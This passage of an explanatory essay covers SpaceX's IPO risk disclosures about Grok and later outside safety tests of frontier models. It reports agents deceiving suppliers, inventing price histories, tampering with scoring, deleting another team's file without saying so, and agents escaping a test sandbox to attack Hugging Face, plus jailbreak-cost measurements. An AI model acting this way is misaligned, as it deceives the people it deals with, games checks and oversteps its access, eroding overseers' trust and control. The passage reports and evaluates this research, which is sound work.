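SpaceX had to describe these problems publicly to list its shares. In April, The Jerusalem Post published a report on a version of the filing in which SpaceX disclosed allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. SpaceX also disclosed official inquiries into its use of AI, covering advertising, consumer protection and harmful content.

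The public version in May named two Grok features: "Spicy" Imagine Mode, which produces sexual images and videos, and "Unhinged" Voice Mode, which has an aggressive personality. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX's warning that these modes could be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". The possible results included misinformation, exploitative imagery and copyright infringement, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*.

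US law requires companies to list their risks, and lawyers tend to list everything, so a listed risk is not necessarily one the company expects to materialise. The money SpaceX set aside for possible litigation losses is better evidence. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that this had reached $530 million by December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images. That is about a sixth of the AI segment's revenue for the year, though only some of the money concerned Grok.

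A scandal could also damage Grok itself. In its June amendment, SpaceX warned that offensive content might drive people away from X, and that losing users or getting worse posts could slow its AI development, because the AI learns partly from those posts. SpaceX also said that federal agencies had provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, so it had much more to lose from angry regulators than xAI had as an independent company.

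These penalties were large enough to matter, yet SpaceX was still offering both modes when it warned investors about them. It had apparently decided they were worth the risk. That trade-off differs from the one in the racing model, where teams give up safety only for speed. Some customers like an "unhinged" voice, but it does not help a company train its next model sooner.

### How later versions of Grok behaved

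Outside tests of the models released after April had mixed results. In July, the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general method of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

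Grok 4.6 did very well in a different test, run by LatchBio. On 1 September SpaceX's AI unit announced in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that LatchBio had tested several models on biology and found Grok the best at refusing dangerous tasks, including disguised ones, while still doing routine work. The company had an obvious reason to publicise this result, but LatchBio did the analysis. The result is compatible with FAR.AI's, because LatchBio tested whether a model recognises a dangerous request, while FAR.AI tested whether it holds out against someone determined to break it. Grok 4.6 may also have been better protected than Grok 4.5.

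Grok 4.7 deceived its suppliers in a business simulation, but so did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model ran a vending machine for a simulated year and tried to make as much money as possible. Grok hid duplicate shipments as a matter of written policy, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories.

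### Cheating on tasks

The worst result for Grok came in December. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran every variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with its scoring, met a goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or did something it should not have done. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

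东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
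| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI unit | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok's 50.9% is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, not the share of scenarios, as Faisal writes. With so few scenarios, the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, but its true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Grok and the best models is much too large to be explained that way.

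Companies at the front seem to have models that cheat less, since OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, but being behind cannot be the whole explanation. Google was well ahead of SpaceX's AI unit on the Intelligence Index in October, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older-generation model, did even worse than Grok. Google's newer models cheated much less, although the company's position in the race was the same for all of them, which shows that the rate depends on how a company trained a particular model. The developers of the four open-weight models also trailed the leaders, yet all four models cheated less than Grok.

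A more likely cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can pass by cheating. A team that was in a hurry or had lost its most experienced people might check its tasks less carefully. Either could have happened at SpaceX's AI unit without anyone deciding that safety was not worth the time. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other situations.

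OpenAI's low rate is not a general measure of its models' honesty. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises with clear rules. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the program that looked for cheating may have missed some. In July, OpenAI agents looking for ways to beat a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This case of cheating, by a leading company's agents, was far more damaging than any in Gray Swan's table.

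Nothing here shows that Nicolls's memo made Grok less safe. The Hitler posts, the sexual images, the loss of the safety team and the release of Grok Code Fast 1 all came before he became president. Grok 4.5's weak safeguards, Grok 4.6's good result in biology and Grok 4.7's cheating came afterward. Someone would have to compare Grok 4.7 with a version from before April on the same 25 scenarios to find out whether the push to catch up made Grok cheat more. Even a clear increase could have come from the departures, the new training data or the work with Cursor.

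Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this because it sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. His idea is still sound, because information is dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas Gray Swan's figures show customers how careful each developer has been. A business that wants an agent to work on its files now has a good reason not to choose Grok 4.7, however cheap it is.
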